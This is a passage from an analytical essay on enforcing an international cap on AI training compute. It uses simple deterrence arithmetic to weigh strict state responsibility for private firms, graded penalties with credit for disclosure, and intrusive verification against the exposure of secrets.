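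The post is frank about leakage. Its author guesses that the equivalent of between 10,000 and 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would escape monitoring, and hopes that this would be too few to matter. At the rough rate used above, one project with the lower number would need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations, while one with the higher number would need 23 days. (The missing chips would probably belong to many different owners, which makes the higher figure less alarming.)

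The most direct discussion of private actors is in the comments, where a reader asked what would stop a drug cartel from building such a system. The author replied that governments would treat this like the spread of weapons of mass destruction, by suppressing smuggling and making it hard to recruit experts. But every government wants to stop such criminals, and a national champion is a different problem because its own government may want to protect it.

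MIRI's enforcement proposal comes close to strict state responsibility. Penalties would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as destroying a country's AI infrastructure. In the post's hypothetical scenario, leaders tell another country to prove that it is not doing dangerous work or lose the means to do it. An honest government that had lost track of one of its companies might be unable to prove this, and bombing a data centre is irreversible. Diplomacy and sanctions would be much easier to defend if the government really did not know what the company was doing.

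### How a denial changes the incentive to cheat

Suppose secretly exceeding the cap is worth 10 to State A, State B would detect the breach with probability 0.5, and the penalty is 30. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 30 = 15, which is more than the gain, so State A is better off complying.

Now suppose State A uses a private company and denies everything, and the denial halves the penalty. This can happen even if nobody believes the denial, because State B's allies may hesitate, or the treaty may reserve its full penalty for breaches a state committed "willfully", as American law did in the ring-magnet case. The expected penalty then falls to 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, and State A gains by cheating.

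In general, State A is deterred only if *p*(1 − *d*)*F* > *G*, where *G* is the gain from cheating, *p* is the probability of detection, *F* is the penalty and *d* is the fraction of the penalty that a denial removes. With these numbers, cheating is worthwhile if a denial removes more than one third of the penalty. State B could also restore deterrence by raising the penalty above 40, so that half of it would still be enough, but it might not be able to impose a penalty that large.

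Strict state responsibility sets *d* to zero. State A then faces an expected penalty of 15 whether it cheats openly or through a company, so the company no longer gives it legal cover.

Making states answer for their firms also penalises honest governments. If an honest government has a 10 per cent chance that one of its firms will break the limit against its wishes, its expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 × 30 = 1.5. Some of this penalty is useful because it encourages prevention. If hiring better inspectors could cut the chance from 10 to 4 per cent, the expected penalty would fall by 0.9, so the government would have a reason to spend up to that amount on them. A rule that excuses ignorance gives it a reason to avoid finding out what its firms are doing.

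The remaining burden may keep honest states out of the agreement, particularly if they have many AI companies and weak regulators. Strict responsibility also works badly if involuntary breaches are very common. If State A cheats, it gains 10 and receives a penalty of 15, for a net result of −5. If it stays honest, its expected result is −15*q*, where *q* is the chance of an involuntary breach. Honesty is the worse option when *q* is above one third, because the gain from cheating then outweighs the added risk of a penalty.

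### Graded penalties and credit for disclosure

A treaty can reduce the burden on honest states without making denials useful again. The penalty could be 30 by default and fall only if the government takes steps that a guilty government would find damaging. It might have to report the breach before anyone else finds it, admit inspectors at once, prosecute the managers and give up the model. Claiming that it did not know would not reduce the penalty.

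Suppose the penalty for a government that does all this is 4 instead of 30. An honest government that discovers a breach would then report it, because the expected penalty for staying silent is 15. If it found and reported every breach by its firms, its overall expected penalty would fall from 1.5 to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

Giving up the model is essential. If State A could order a run worth 10, confess, take a penalty of 4 and keep the result, it would still gain 6, so the credit would make the breach worthwhile. Even a government that surrendered the model might keep some of the gain, because its engineers would remember what they had learned and the army might already have used the system. With a penalty of 4, State A would lose by breaching and confessing only if it kept less than 40 per cent of the gain. The credit should therefore shrink as time passes, which would also discourage delays like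 OpenAI's in the Medicare case.

Deadlines should be set so that a government starts losing credit when one of its agencies learns of the breach, or should have learned of it, even if no minister knows yet. Otherwise officials would have a reason to keep bad news from their ministers.

There is also a case for deliberately imperfect enforcement. George Downs and David Rocke made it for trade agreements in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), a year before they and Peter Barsoom argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Governments that sign a trade agreement do not know what pressures they will later face at home. If the penalty for any breach were very severe, they would refuse to sign or would promise very little. A milder penalty lets a government break a rule under exceptional pressure, accept the penalty and return to compliance, but it must still be high enough to prevent routine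 cheating.

Mistakes and accidents strengthen that case. Suppose an agreement has ten honest parties. Each has a 10 per cent chance of an involuntary breach in any year, and the others have a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. The chance of at least one detected breach in a year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If a single detected breach ended the agreement, it would probably collapse within two years without anyone cheating.

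But trade breaches are easier to repair. A government can lift an illegal tariff, and its partners can recover most of what they lost. A forbidden model could give its owner a lasting military advantage, and deleting it would not remove every copy or erase what the engineers had learned. Leniency therefore makes sense for small overruns and prompt confessions, but is hard to justify for a large training run that a government hid. States A and B would be unwise to reduce the penalty for such a run merely because the government used a private company.

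### Better verification and exposed secrets

Better inspections could be an alternative to strict responsibility. If they raised the probability of detection from 0.5 to 0.7, the halved penalty would be just enough to deter, since 0.7 × 15 = 10.5. An honest state's expected penalty would be 0.1 × 10.5 = 1.05, less than the 1.5 it would face under the strict rule.

The objection is that inspectors who learn enough to catch a cheat may also learn how to harm an honest state. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off has prevented many arms agreements. In a data centre, a foreign inspector might see how a company trains its models, which customers it serves and where its security is weak, or even find a way to steal the model. On the numbers above, an honest state would prefer strict responsibility if the extra inspections exposed secrets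 worth more than 0.45 to it (1.5 minus 1.05). A leading laboratory's methods could easily be worth more than that.

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could compromise sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They would limit verification to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, have both sides examine any monitoring device, and use methods that confirm an answer without revealing the data behind it. For example, a device might report only that a run stayed below the cap.

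Such methods would greatly weaken the objection, but many of them do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology, which helps detection but puts more secrets at risk. Until the technology improves, States A and B would probably need some combination of intrusive inspections and a harsher rule on responsibility. The harsher rule would not require anyone to disclose information about their models, but it is of little use against a breach that nobody detects.
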